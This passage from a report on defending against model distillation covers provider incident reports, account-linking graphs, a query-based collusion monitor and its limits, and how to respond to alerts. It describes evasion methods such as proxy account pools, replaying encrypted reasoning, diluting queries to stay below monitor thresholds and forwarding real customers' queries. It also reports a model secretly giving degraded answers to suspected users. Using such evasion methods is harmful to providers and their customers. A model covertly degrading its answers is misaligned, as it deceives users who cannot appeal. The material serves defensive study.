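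Reviewers also need to know why a detector flagged someone. In some recent detectors, a language model reads a written account of each employee's day, and the alarm score measures how badly the model predicts the text. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), which tested such detectors on CERT, points out that the score shows which parts of the day were hard to predict, but not what the model relied on. A reviewer can't give an employee's manager that score as an explanation, but with the cumulative-sum test, the reviewer can list the ten daily counts and ask what the clerk was working on from day 4.

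## Detecting extraction spread over many accounts

Most of these detectors compare one account with its own past activity or with its peers, so they can miss an extraction divided among many accounts, as in the earlier example of one person directing 500 employees' accounts. Model providers face the same problem on a larger scale because almost anyone can open an account.

### What providers have reported

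In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

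In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much larger campaign of over 151 million exchanges between May and July, which the company attributed to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and submitted it in another, a method described earlier under access tokens. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI doesn't know whether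 all the activity was related, and its figures count attempts, some of which may have failed.

The load on each account varied enormously. The first three rows use Anthropic's figures, and the last uses OpenAI's.

| Campaign and period | Accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Attributed to Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
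| Attributed to Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
| OpenAI's July case, 2 days | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 2 |

A typical employee at the example firm sends 40 queries a day, so a per-account query limit would catch only the first of these. OpenAI's accounts may have sent more queries than the last row shows, because that row counts only prompts that matched the extraction pattern.

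### Who was responsible

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of text tokens from American models. The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

Outsiders can't check most of these claims. Anthropic names the kinds of evidence behind its February attributions, including network addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners, but doesn't provide the underlying data. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence when it blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity. At least one date in the agencies' advisory looks wrong. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late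 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. CyberScoop asked the company for comment on OpenAI's later accusation, but its article contains no reply. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the agencies' accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The Chinese embassy had already called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

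A provider doesn't need to settle who ordered a campaign before it can act. It does need to know which accounts belong together.

### A graph of accounts

An investigator can build a graph of accounts, linking any two that share something unusual. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic reported shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. Each kind of link also has innocent explanations.

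| Link | What the provider compares | Why unrelated users may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Cards and billing details | One company pays for several customers' accounts |
| Network | Internet (IP) addresses and hosting companies | An office or university puts everyone behind one address |
| Device | Software settings, or the key bound to an access token | A shared library computer; identical laptops |
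| Timing | When accounts start, pause and take over from each other | Office hours; scheduled jobs that start at midnight |

A link between two accounts is stronger evidence of a common operator when unrelated accounts rarely share it. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and one operator runs 5,000 of them. The chance that two randomly chosen accounts both belong to that operator is about 0.005², or 1 in 40,000.

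Suppose that 30% of the operator's pairs share a network address, compared with 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs. A shared address is then 3,000 times as likely within the operator's pool, which raises the chance that a matching pair belongs to the operator to about 7%. If 20% of the operator's pairs share a payment card, compared with one in a million unrelated pairs, a shared card on its own raises that chance to about 83%. If the two links were independent, a pair that shared both would almost certainly belong to the operator. But colleagues in one office often share both, so the second link adds much less than it would if the links were independent.

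The simplest way to use the graph is to treat every connected set of accounts as one group. This can link accounts that have nothing directly in common. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, then A and C are in the same group. But one false link can merge two innocent groups. A consultant who signs in from the same laptop at two client firms, each with 500 accounts, would connect all 1,000.

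### Offices and resellers

If the example firm's 2,000 employees each had a separate account with a provider and shared one office network address, matching accounts by address would falsely link 1,999,000 pairs of accounts. The provider could ignore any address shared by more than 50 accounts, but it would then also ignore a proxy service that runs thousands of accounts from one address. A better rule would keep the link but also require a second one that a shared office would not explain, such as coordinated activity outside office hours. Matching by address can also miss real links, because people who use virtual private networks may appear under several addresses.

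Resellers cause a different mistake, because one reseller's accounts can serve many unrelated customers. Anthropic found that some accounts in the pools it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate investigation, an account that might have looked like a single researcher's was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider that attributed all of such a pool's requests to one company would overstate that company's extraction and might blame it for someone else's.

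ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes open-source relay tools that hide where requests come from and spread them over thousands of accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI say some intermediaries strip identifying metadata as a normal part of their service. The agencies therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries compare what they see, since a campaign can use all three and switch routes automatically when one blocks it.

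Inside the example firm, payment and network links are nearly useless, because the firm pays for every account and everyone uses its network. Keys are better evidence, since two employees' access tokens should never be bound to the same key. The firm can also compare which documents the accounts retrieve. If 20 clerks in one team each retrieve 400 documents a month, they may cover only 4,000 distinct ones because of the overlap described earlier. Twenty stolen accounts working through separate parts of a list would cover close to 8,000. The comparison works only within a team, because people in different jobs read different files.

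### Three usage indicators

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend three indicators that a provider can check on each account without a graph.

One signal is the ratio of subscription price to usage. The agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a customer pays $200 a month and uses $4,000 worth of text tokens at normal API prices, several people may be sharing the account. The account could also belong to one developer who leaves agents running overnight.

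Another sign is a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. Honest customers often start with a few tests, but a firm that switches from another provider may bring all its traffic on the first day. The third sign is enterprise-scale throughput, which is most suspicious on an account whose holder claims to be an individual.

These indicators suit campaigns that use each account heavily. At six requests per day, the accounts in the Moonshot case would probably trigger none of them, so the provider would need evidence from the whole group.

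### Comparing what accounts ask

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) studies what a provider can still detect from the questions alone when the operators have removed every useful link in payment, network and device data.

The data come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Khilar designed the monitor on about one million English messages from April 2023 to April 2024, treating each hashed IP address as one account. Repeated testing on the same 24 weeks could inflate the results, so Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. That run provides the best evidence in the paper because the later weeks played no part in the design.

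In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 honest ones and together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each. Each sent no more than a typical honest account, so they could not be identified by query volume alone. The simplest campaign used questions from MetaMathQA, a collection of generated maths problems.

The monitor first makes a fingerprint of each account's questions. It turns every query x into an embedding φ(x), the kind of list of numbers used by the earlier detectors, and then calculates

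ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−i ω·φ(x))

over all the account's queries. Each term acts like an arrow of length 1, and ω is a random setting that determines which way the arrow points. If an account asks 33 questions about one subject, the arrows point in similar directions and their sum can approach 33. If the subjects are unrelated, the arrows mostly cancel and leave a sum of about √33, or 6. The monitor repeats this for 300 settings and subtracts what ordinary traffic in the previous four weeks would have produced. It also adjusts for how much ordinary traffic varies. What remains shows how an account differs from normal, even if it asks about a popular subject.

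### The cross-account matrix

The monitor then compares every pair of accounts in a matrix, where an entry is large if the two accounts differ from normal in the same way. The matrix's top eigenvector gives the most weight to the accounts that share these differences most strongly. The monitor selects the smallest group of accounts that carries half of this weight.

The plain matrix also contains each account's comparison with itself, so one honest person with a strong interest can dominate it. Suppose three colluding accounts each differ from normal by 6 units towards maths, and one honest student differs by 10 units towards chemistry. If the colluders mix in ordinary questions so that only half of their queries are about maths, each colluding account's difference falls to 3 units.

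| | Plain matrix, undiluted campaign | Plain matrix, diluted campaign | Hollowed matrix, diluted campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colluding accounts | 3 × 6² = 108 | 3 × 3² = 27 | 2 |
| One chemistry student | 10² = 100 | 100 | 0 |

Each number measures how strongly a group stands out. After dilution, the student stands out more than the colluders in the plain matrix. Khilar's improved version, the hollowed matrix, removes each account's comparison with itself and scales all accounts to the same length, so only direction counts. The colluders still point the same way after dilution, and the student scores zero because no other account shares its direction. This example omits a step in which the monitor removes any change that all accounts share that week.

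Finally, the monitor scores the chosen group by comparing how concentrated its questions are at two scales:

T = ln(S_coarse) − ln(S_fine)

S is 1 for unrelated questions and larger for concentrated ones. It rises at the coarse scale when questions share a subject, and at the fine scale when they are near-copies. A group with an S of 60 at the coarse scale and 2 at the fine scale scores ln(60/2), or 3.4. A group that sends near-copies of one text might have values of 60 and 20, which give a score of ln(60/20), or 1.1.

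### Setting the threshold from whole weeks

The monitor's threshold should reflect how high honest groups normally score. Khilar calculates the same score for whole past weeks and sets the threshold at the level that only 1% of harmless windows exceeded, where a window is the set of accounts that the monitor tests together for one week.

Shuffling accounts or queries from many weeks is a common but flawed way to simulate normal traffic. It separates honest people who were acting together, such as students with the same homework deadline, so normal weeks look calmer than they are. Fixed thresholds also fail. The thresholds Khilar set once from early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of 1%.

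On the 17 untouched weeks, three versions of the monitor gave these results.

| Version | False-positive rate, harmless windows | Simple campaign detected | Half-diluted campaign detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix | 1.8% | 86% | 0% |
| Hollowed matrix | 1.9% | 100% | 57% |
| Hollowed matrix, best of up to 20 groups | 1.9% | 97% | 0% |

Across the settings that Khilar tried on these weeks, the three versions detected simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of windows. The hollowed matrix detected diluted campaigns in 50% to 96% of windows, and did best when applied to all of a week's active accounts together. Searching 20 groups instead gives honest groups 20 chances to score highly, so the threshold has to rise.

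Khilar also retested the traffic-window detector of Liu and colleagues, which compares a window of queries with past harmless traffic. It raised false alarms in 11.6% of harmless windows against a target of 1%, while the plain-matrix monitor did so in 0.7%. For a provider that tests one window a week, 11.6% means about six false alarms a year, whereas the 1% target would give about one every two years. Liu and colleagues had reported 0.3%, but mostly on benchmark questions, which don't drift from week to week as real conversations do. Khilar's retest used its own version of the detector and the 24 weeks of data on which the monitor's design was developed, so it doesn't establish how the original detector would perform. When Khilar set both thresholds in hindsight to give exactly 1% false alarms, the traffic-window detector caught 58% of simple campaigns and the plain matrix caught 80%.

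### The barrier set by honest users

The monitor always finds some group that stands out, because honest users coordinate too. They follow the news, paste the same templates and run company scripts from several accounts. To be detected, a campaign has to stand out more than they do, and Khilar calls this threshold the "benign-coordination barrier". If the most distinctive honest group scores above 3.4 in only 1% of weeks, the barrier is 3.4, and the monitor misses a campaign that scores 3.2.

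Suppose honest users who look exactly like the campaign appear in 5% of weeks. The monitor can't tell the two apart, so it must raise an alarm equally often for both. If it caught the campaign half the time, it would also raise false alarms in half of that 5%, or 2.5% of all weeks. To keep false alarms at 1%, it can catch the campaign at most 20% of the time. In general, the detection rate can't exceed

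α / π

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and π is the share of weeks in which such honest users appear. A better algorithm can't improve on this limit if it uses the same information.

Each provider has to measure the barrier on its own traffic. In the weeks Khilar used for development, the strongest shared pattern among honest accounts was 1.14 times as strong as in shuffled data, compared with 2.22 times in the weeks not used for development, even though both periods came from the same chat service.

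### How long detection takes

A campaign that rarely crosses the barrier in any single week may still leave evidence that adds up. For the best possible test, the average number of weeks until an alarm is roughly

ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the false-alarm probability the provider accepts for the whole test, and D measures how different a campaign week looks from a harmless one. The formula assumes that the campaign continues and that the weeks are independent.

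Suppose the monitor produces a weekly warning in 10% of harmless weeks and 50% of campaign weeks. Then

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51

With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so detection takes about 4.6/0.51, or nine weeks. The last column assumes 1,640 queries a week.

| Warnings in campaign weeks | D | Weeks until detection | Answers taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.76 | 2.6 | 4,300 |
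| 50% | 0.51 | 9 | 15,000 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 104 | 170,000 |

Reducing the warning rate from 50% to 20% gives the distiller almost two extra years. Detection is still certain in theory, but the distiller may have trained several models before it happens.

A practical test takes longer to detect obvious campaigns because the provider doesn't know in advance what a campaign week will look like. Khilar describes one that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. The evidence must reach 4.6 to raise an alarm, and a single week can add at most about 2.24, so even a blatant campaign takes about three weeks to detect. Acting on the first weekly alarm is faster, but about a quarter of harmless 16-week runs in the untouched data produced a false alarm. Khilar didn't measure how long the slower test would take with the hollowed matrix, the most useful version of the monitor.

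### When few accounts collude

The 50 colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in Khilar's weekly windows. At a provider with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. Khilar found no version of the monitor that worked well enough to use when 2.5% or fewer of the accounts were colluding. In larger populations, the best attempt caught only 3% to 10% of diluted campaigns and raised false alarms in 5% of harmless windows.

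The plain-matrix monitor failed because it couldn't find the campaign's 50 accounts among so many honest groups. When Khilar gave it those accounts, their score exceeded the threshold even in a population of 10,000.

Links between accounts can help a provider find the rest of a campaign. When Khilar supplied 30% of the colluding accounts and searched for the accounts with the most similar questions, the method recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. In a campaign of 50 accounts, a provider that links 15 through a payment card could therefore find at least 48. These results depend on knowing the campaign's size and on a threshold set with hindsight, so a real investigation would be less accurate.

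The example firm's share of colluding accounts would be closer to those in Khilar's tests than a large provider's would be. One person controlling 500 of its 2,000 accounts would have 25% of them, and someone who stole 50 would have 2.5%. However, the method relies on unusual topics, and questions about the firm's own contracts would look much like everyone else's work.

### Benchmarking that looks like extraction

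Companies often run a benchmark on a model before they buy access, and they may split the job among several accounts to finish sooner. When Khilar simulated honest users running a maths benchmark from ten accounts in the untouched weeks, the plain matrix flagged them in 87% of windows and the hollowed matrix in 100%, compared with 86% and 100% for the simple extraction campaign.

Khilar designed the score to detect generated questions with duplicates removed, but in development tests the monitor caught campaigns of human-written maths questions more often than generated ones (94% against 79%). The monitor instead detects groups that share an unusual subject, whatever their purpose. A reviewer has to find out the purpose another way, such as by asking the customer.

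In the development tests, at least 94% of the accounts in a flagged group were colluding, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of all colluding accounts. After an alarm, reviewers therefore still have to find most of the colluding accounts.

Like the traffic-window detector, the monitor becomes much less sensitive if its sample of past traffic already contains a campaign. In the untouched weeks, this contamination reduced the hollowed matrix's detection of a simple campaign from 98% to 32%. In one development test, keeping an older sample for comparison helped partly but caused more false alarms.

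### The price of staying hidden

A distiller who wants to stay hidden has to send questions that honest users might also send, and most of those teach a new model little. Khilar calculates how many useful questions a distiller can add before an ideal monitor notices:

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

Here p is the share of honest queries that are useful to the distiller, and n is the total number of queries. In the chat data, p was 1.48% for maths. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, the formula allows about 51 useful queries beyond the 290 or so that honest users would send anyway. Sending four times as many queries only doubles the number of extra useful queries. The limit holds only if the monitor already knows which accounts to watch, so a real provider can't rely on it.

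Khilar also trained a small model (360 million parameters) on the answers each campaign would have collected. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. After 3,000 queries from the simple campaign, its score rose by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a half-diluted campaign. The best campaign that evaded every version of the monitor raised the score by 4.4 points, 42% of the simple campaign's gain.

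These gains are a weak guide to what a large company could achieve. The tests used one small model, two training runs per campaign and 400 test problems, with answers taken from existing datasets instead of live requests to the target. A slightly larger model that already knew some maths gained 9.8 points from only 100 questions, and diluting the campaign did not measurably reduce that gain. Staying hidden substantially reduced the gains only when the new model had to learn a skill it lacked.

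A company with its own customers can use their questions instead of inventing realistic ones. In the Moonshot case, Anthropic says the company silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers for training. If the forwarded questions look exactly like those from Claude's ordinary users, the α/π limit applies and a monitor that reads only questions can't tell the two apart. Khilar did not simulate this case, and forwarding may leave other traces, such as several people's conversations mixed together in one account. Anthropic did find the accounts. It says it identifies proxy networks from irregular activity and metadata, which are still available when the questions look ordinary.

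## What happens after an alert

When the cumulative-sum test flags the clerk on day 10, the firm knows only that the clerk has been retrieving more new documents than usual. It could keep a fuller log, close the account or do something in between. The firm should require stronger evidence for responses that would do more harm to an innocent clerk.

### From closer logging to banning a network

The table orders the main responses by severity, for the example firm and for a model provider.

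| Response | Evidence needed | Delay | Harm if the alert is false | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | One weak signal | None, but it stops nothing | The firm stores more private text | To the data protection officer, once the case closes |
| Lower limits | One strong signal or two weak ones | Until the next request | Slower work, or a failed overnight job | To the security team, same day |
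| Renewed identity check | A sign that someone else is using the account | Until the next request | A minute's interruption; an unattended program stops | To the help desk, which checks identity another way |
| Blocking a request | A high score for that request | None | One missing answer, perhaps with a charge | To support, quoting the request ID |
| Revoking access | Signs of theft, or a fast loss in progress | Seconds to minutes | Lost working hours; an outage if many people share the account | To the security team, within the hour |
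| Banning an account | Several kinds of evidence and a human review | Hours to weeks | A customer loses a product it depends on | To a reviewer who didn't make the decision |
| Banning a network | Strong links, plus separate evidence on each account | Hours to weeks | Many innocent customers lose access at once | Separately for each account |

How quickly to act depends on the pace of the loss as well as the strength of the evidence. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, L the loss while the firm waits for a reviewer, and C the harm of locking out an innocent user. Locking the account at once makes sense if

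p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an alert has a 3% chance of being real, a review takes two hours, a lockout costs an honest employee $200 of work, and the firm values each document at $50. The clerk takes 8 extra documents a day, or about 2 in two hours, so the expected loss from waiting is $3 and the expected cost of locking out an honest employee is $194. The firm should wait. A script could take a full monthly budget of 1,000 documents, worth $50,000. The expected loss from waiting is then $1,500, so the firm should lock the account even though the alert is probably false. At one query a second, the script would finish in 200 seconds, so software has to make this decision and a person can review it afterwards.

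Automatic restrictions should expire, perhaps after 24 hours, unless a reviewer renews them. Otherwise a false alert that nobody reads becomes a permanent restriction.

Asking users to verify their identity again after an alert can distinguish a thief from the account's owner, but it won't catch an insider misusing their own account. An automated nightly job can't respond to an identity check, so the system should ask the person responsible for the job instead.

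Bans take longer because someone has to establish which accounts belong together. In OpenAI's July case, low-volume activity began on July 1, almost four weeks before OpenAI fully stopped it, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, tightened sign-up and widened its monitoring for related networks. Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to the French technology site Clubic. At the pace of the busiest day attributed to Alibaba, a network could have collected about 250,000 answers in two hours.

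Banning every account in a suspicious group risks banning innocent ones. In Khilar's development tests, the lowest share of colluding accounts in a group was 94%. At that rate, a group of 50 would include three innocent accounts.

### Notices and appeals

Some honest customers will look like distillers because distillation is a normal part of the business. The US think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers tools for making custom versions of its models through distillation. A provider could let customers register such projects in advance so that reviewers could check alerts against the register.

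Simple triggers cause needless alarm. In 2024, OpenAI emailed some users threatening to cut off their access to its new reasoning models, as PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* describes. One user claimed that including the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to trigger a warning. Someone who writes about how such models work would use those words often, and so would get repeated false alerts.

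A useful notice gives the request ID, the general reason for the decision, how long it lasts and where to appeal. It doesn't have to disclose the threshold or the exact signals. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells customers that the model's filters screen for content related to weapons of mass destruction and sometimes block legitimate requests. A banned customer also needs a way to appeal without signing in to the banned account.

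An operator with 5,000 banned accounts could file 5,000 appeals. The provider can ask for evidence that a real business can easily supply but that is hard to fake thousands of times, such as a video call with the company's registered director. The provider should also consider that a thief may have used the account, in which case the owner needs help securing it.

### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

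On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the data harvested from Claude by about 90–99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists other measures, including a two-stage classifier (a program that sorts requests into harmless and suspicious), usage caps, and charges for blocked requests.

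Anthropic has described the two-stage design for an earlier filter with a different purpose. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which adds about 1% to the computing required. Suppose the first stage flags 2% of harmless requests and the second wrongly blocks 4% of those. The system then wrongly blocks 0.08% of harmless requests, and the second stage examines only 200,000 of every 10 million. If each stage catches 95% of the extraction attempts it receives, the two together catch about 90%.

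Anthropic claims a false-positive rate of less than 0.1%, but The Straits Times and The Tribune don't specify what the figure is a share of. It is most likely a share of harmless requests, since the classifier judges requests. Anthropic used a similar base for an earlier filter in 2025, when it reported that an extra 0.38% of production traffic was refused, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*. In that case, 10 million harmless requests would produce fewer than 10,000 wrongful blocks. If the figure were instead a share of all blocked requests, fewer than 10 in every 10,000 blocks would be wrong.

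A few blocks don't justify banning an account, even when the filter wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of harmless requests. At that rate, a customer that sends 100,000 harmless requests a day could have up to 100 of them blocked, assuming errors are spread evenly across customers. The share of blocks that are correct also depends on the number of attacks. With 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 extraction attempts, a filter that catches 90% of the attempts would make 900 correct blocks and up to 10,000 wrong ones. With a million attempts, about 99% of its blocks would be correct.

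Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before generating an answer. It charges where it estimates the filter's error rate to be below 0.1%, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. At the prices used earlier, the input of a typical query costs about 2 cents, so a million blocked attempts would cost an extractor $20,000, while 10,000 wrongful blocks would cost honest customers $200 in total. Customers may still reasonably object to paying for the provider's mistake, and the provider could easily refund them automatically after a successful appeal. If an extractor is using a stolen account, the account's owner is charged.

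Anthropic measured the 90% to 99% fall itself, and no independent auditor has confirmed it. The figure is based on text tokens of Claude's reasoning taken through Anthropic's own platform. As KultureGeek points out, a fall on that platform doesn't prove that the extractors gave up or that they aren't using other providers. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to recognise, so some of the fall could be due to extractors learning to hide better.

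Even a much smaller distillation campaign could still obtain valuable outputs. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says a copied model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its makers obtain. Cutting a campaign of 151 million exchanges, like the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, by 99% would still leave about 1.5 million.

Proxy services replace banned accounts, so the number of bans measures how active Anthropic has been but not how much loss it prevented. The number of answers an account collects before its ban would be more informative. If a fraudulent account costs $20 and collects 10,000 answers, it adds 0.2 cents to the price of each answer. If a faster ban cuts the total to 200 answers, the account adds 10 cents to the price of each.

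Anthropic says it turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of text tokens. It also admits it doesn't know how long its protections will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic.

### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports how often automated attacks recovered a model's hidden reasoning in an internal test. The attacks adapted to the system's responses.

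| Reasoning targeted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives the figures for the current request. If each successful attack yields one record of reasoning, an extractor would need 270 times as many attempts to collect the same number of records from earlier requests, and about 25 times as many from current ones.

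OpenAI ran the test on its own models. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two columns, so the safeguards may not account for the whole improvement. The results are also averages, whereas a real extractor would use whichever attacking model worked best. OpenAI used six, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. If each had equal weight, a 0.2% average could mean that five failed completely and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time.

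OpenAI also tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps in training another model. It trained two copies of the same small model on programming and defensive security tasks. One learned from the exact reasoning, and the other from what customers normally see, including answers and summaries of the reasoning. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the most computing power tested. With less, the other copy did better. Hiding the reasoning may therefore limit what someone gains by training a model on another model's outputs, but ordinary answers are still useful for training.

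OpenAI took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week on its live service during 2026. Like the number of Anthropic's bans, this figure measures enforcement activity, and it could rise because of more attacks, better detection or operators opening more accounts after each ban. Testing whether attacks succeed comes closer to measuring prevention, but it doesn't show how much data real extractors obtained.

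### Answers altered in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation recommends that providers "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make the data less valuable. An extractor may not notice the change. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options including less detailed reasoning, inconsistent style and correct information presented through different lines of reasoning. Providers can also send a suspected operator's requests to a weaker model without telling the operator.

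A model trained on altered answers also learns their faults. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that changes how a model chooses its words so that other models learn poorly from its written reasoning. In a talk about the paper, a speaker reported that at a setting where the original model still solved 80% of a set of maths problems, the copy's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. Most of the reasoning looked normal, but some of it contained odd fragments, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

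Extractors can look for such faults and discard the affected answers. The speaker expected a filter could get around the method, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies already use quality checks to detect countermeasures. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a contest in which the provider must keep its answers useful while the extractor adapts. This is difficult for the provider because the qualities that make an answer useful can also make it easier to imitate.

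A secret response does have one advantage over a ban, because the operator doesn't immediately know to switch accounts. An operator who receives altered answers may spend weeks collecting bad data and discover it only when the new model performs poorly.

A wrongly suspected customer may not notice altered answers either. Suppose a provider secretly alters the answers it gives to 100 accounts, of which it has correctly suspected 90. If the ten innocent customers each send 1,000 requests a day, they receive 300,000 altered answers in 30 days. One may ship faulty code, and another may abandon a project because the model seems incapable of it. They can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and they pay for a better product than they receive.

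The advice is somewhat unclear about how sure a provider should be before altering answers. Its summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while CyberInsider and Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describe altered answers as a response to high-confidence cases. Help Net Security reports that the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. This disclosure protects published test results but not ordinary customers.

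### The case for open refusal

When a provider openly refuses a request, the customer knows that an answer is missing and can complain or use another model. The provider can use those complaints to find and correct false alerts. If it secretly alters answers instead, innocent customers don't know there is anything to report, and the provider may keep underestimating its error rate.

Anthropic tried responding to suspected distillation without telling the user. In June 2026, Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* described Claude Fable 5 as deliberately unhelpful in response to distillation attempts. That month, Anthropic apologised for the model's invisible safeguards, calling them "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

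In the same statement, Anthropic said it had preferred invisible safeguards because attackers can repeatedly test visible ones, and making those robust takes time. Invisible safeguards could target fewer requests and let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. These advantages are real, but they mostly concern the provider's schedule, and the harm falls on innocent customers.

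Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a more open restriction on how developers can edit conversations that contain encrypted reasoning. For several models, the restriction applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The API returns an error if a request breaks the rule, unless the developer has chosen a setting that removes the affected reasoning and lets the request through. Some honest developers still have to change their software, particularly if it shortens long conversations, and the setting can increase their output charges.

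A provider should refuse openly, rather than secretly alter its answers, unless it has strong evidence against a particular account and a person has reviewed that evidence. At that point the provider could justify a ban, so altering answers would at least not be a way to act on evidence too weak for one.

### Sharing indicators between providers

Suppose an operator sends 300 requests a day from one address range to each of five providers, and each provider investigates ranges that send more than 1,000 a day. None of them investigates, although together they receive 1,500. Help Net Security lists network addresses, domains, third-party services, request volumes and timing patterns among the indicators that providers can share to find such campaigns.

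Companies already share some of what they find. Industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped Anthropic attribute some of the campaigns it reported in February, according to TechInformed. OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House also plans to give American AI companies information about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International.

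The same metadata can identify individuals. TechInformed reports that Anthropic used it to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Records of a customer's request times and volumes can also reveal when its staff work and how fast its business is growing, which would be useful to a rival provider.

Hashing IP addresses before sharing them has the same weakness as hashing names. IPv4, the older and still common type, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, which a laptop could hash in 36 minutes at the earlier rate. Adding a secret key to the hash would not stop the providers that share the key from recovering the addresses.

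Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a university's address and four others block it automatically, the university loses five suppliers, and four of them have no evidence of their own for judging an appeal. Each provider should therefore treat a shared indicator as a reason to check its own logs. Each shared entry needs a source, a confidence level and an expiry date, and the provider that supplied it must be able to send a correction. Providers can usually leave prompts and customers' names out of the entries.

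### When the account belongs to an employee

An employer needs a more careful process than a provider because it may dismiss someone or report them to the police, while a provider can end its contract with a customer it doesn't trust. The employer also has more ways to find out what happened, including project lists, building records and a conversation with the person.

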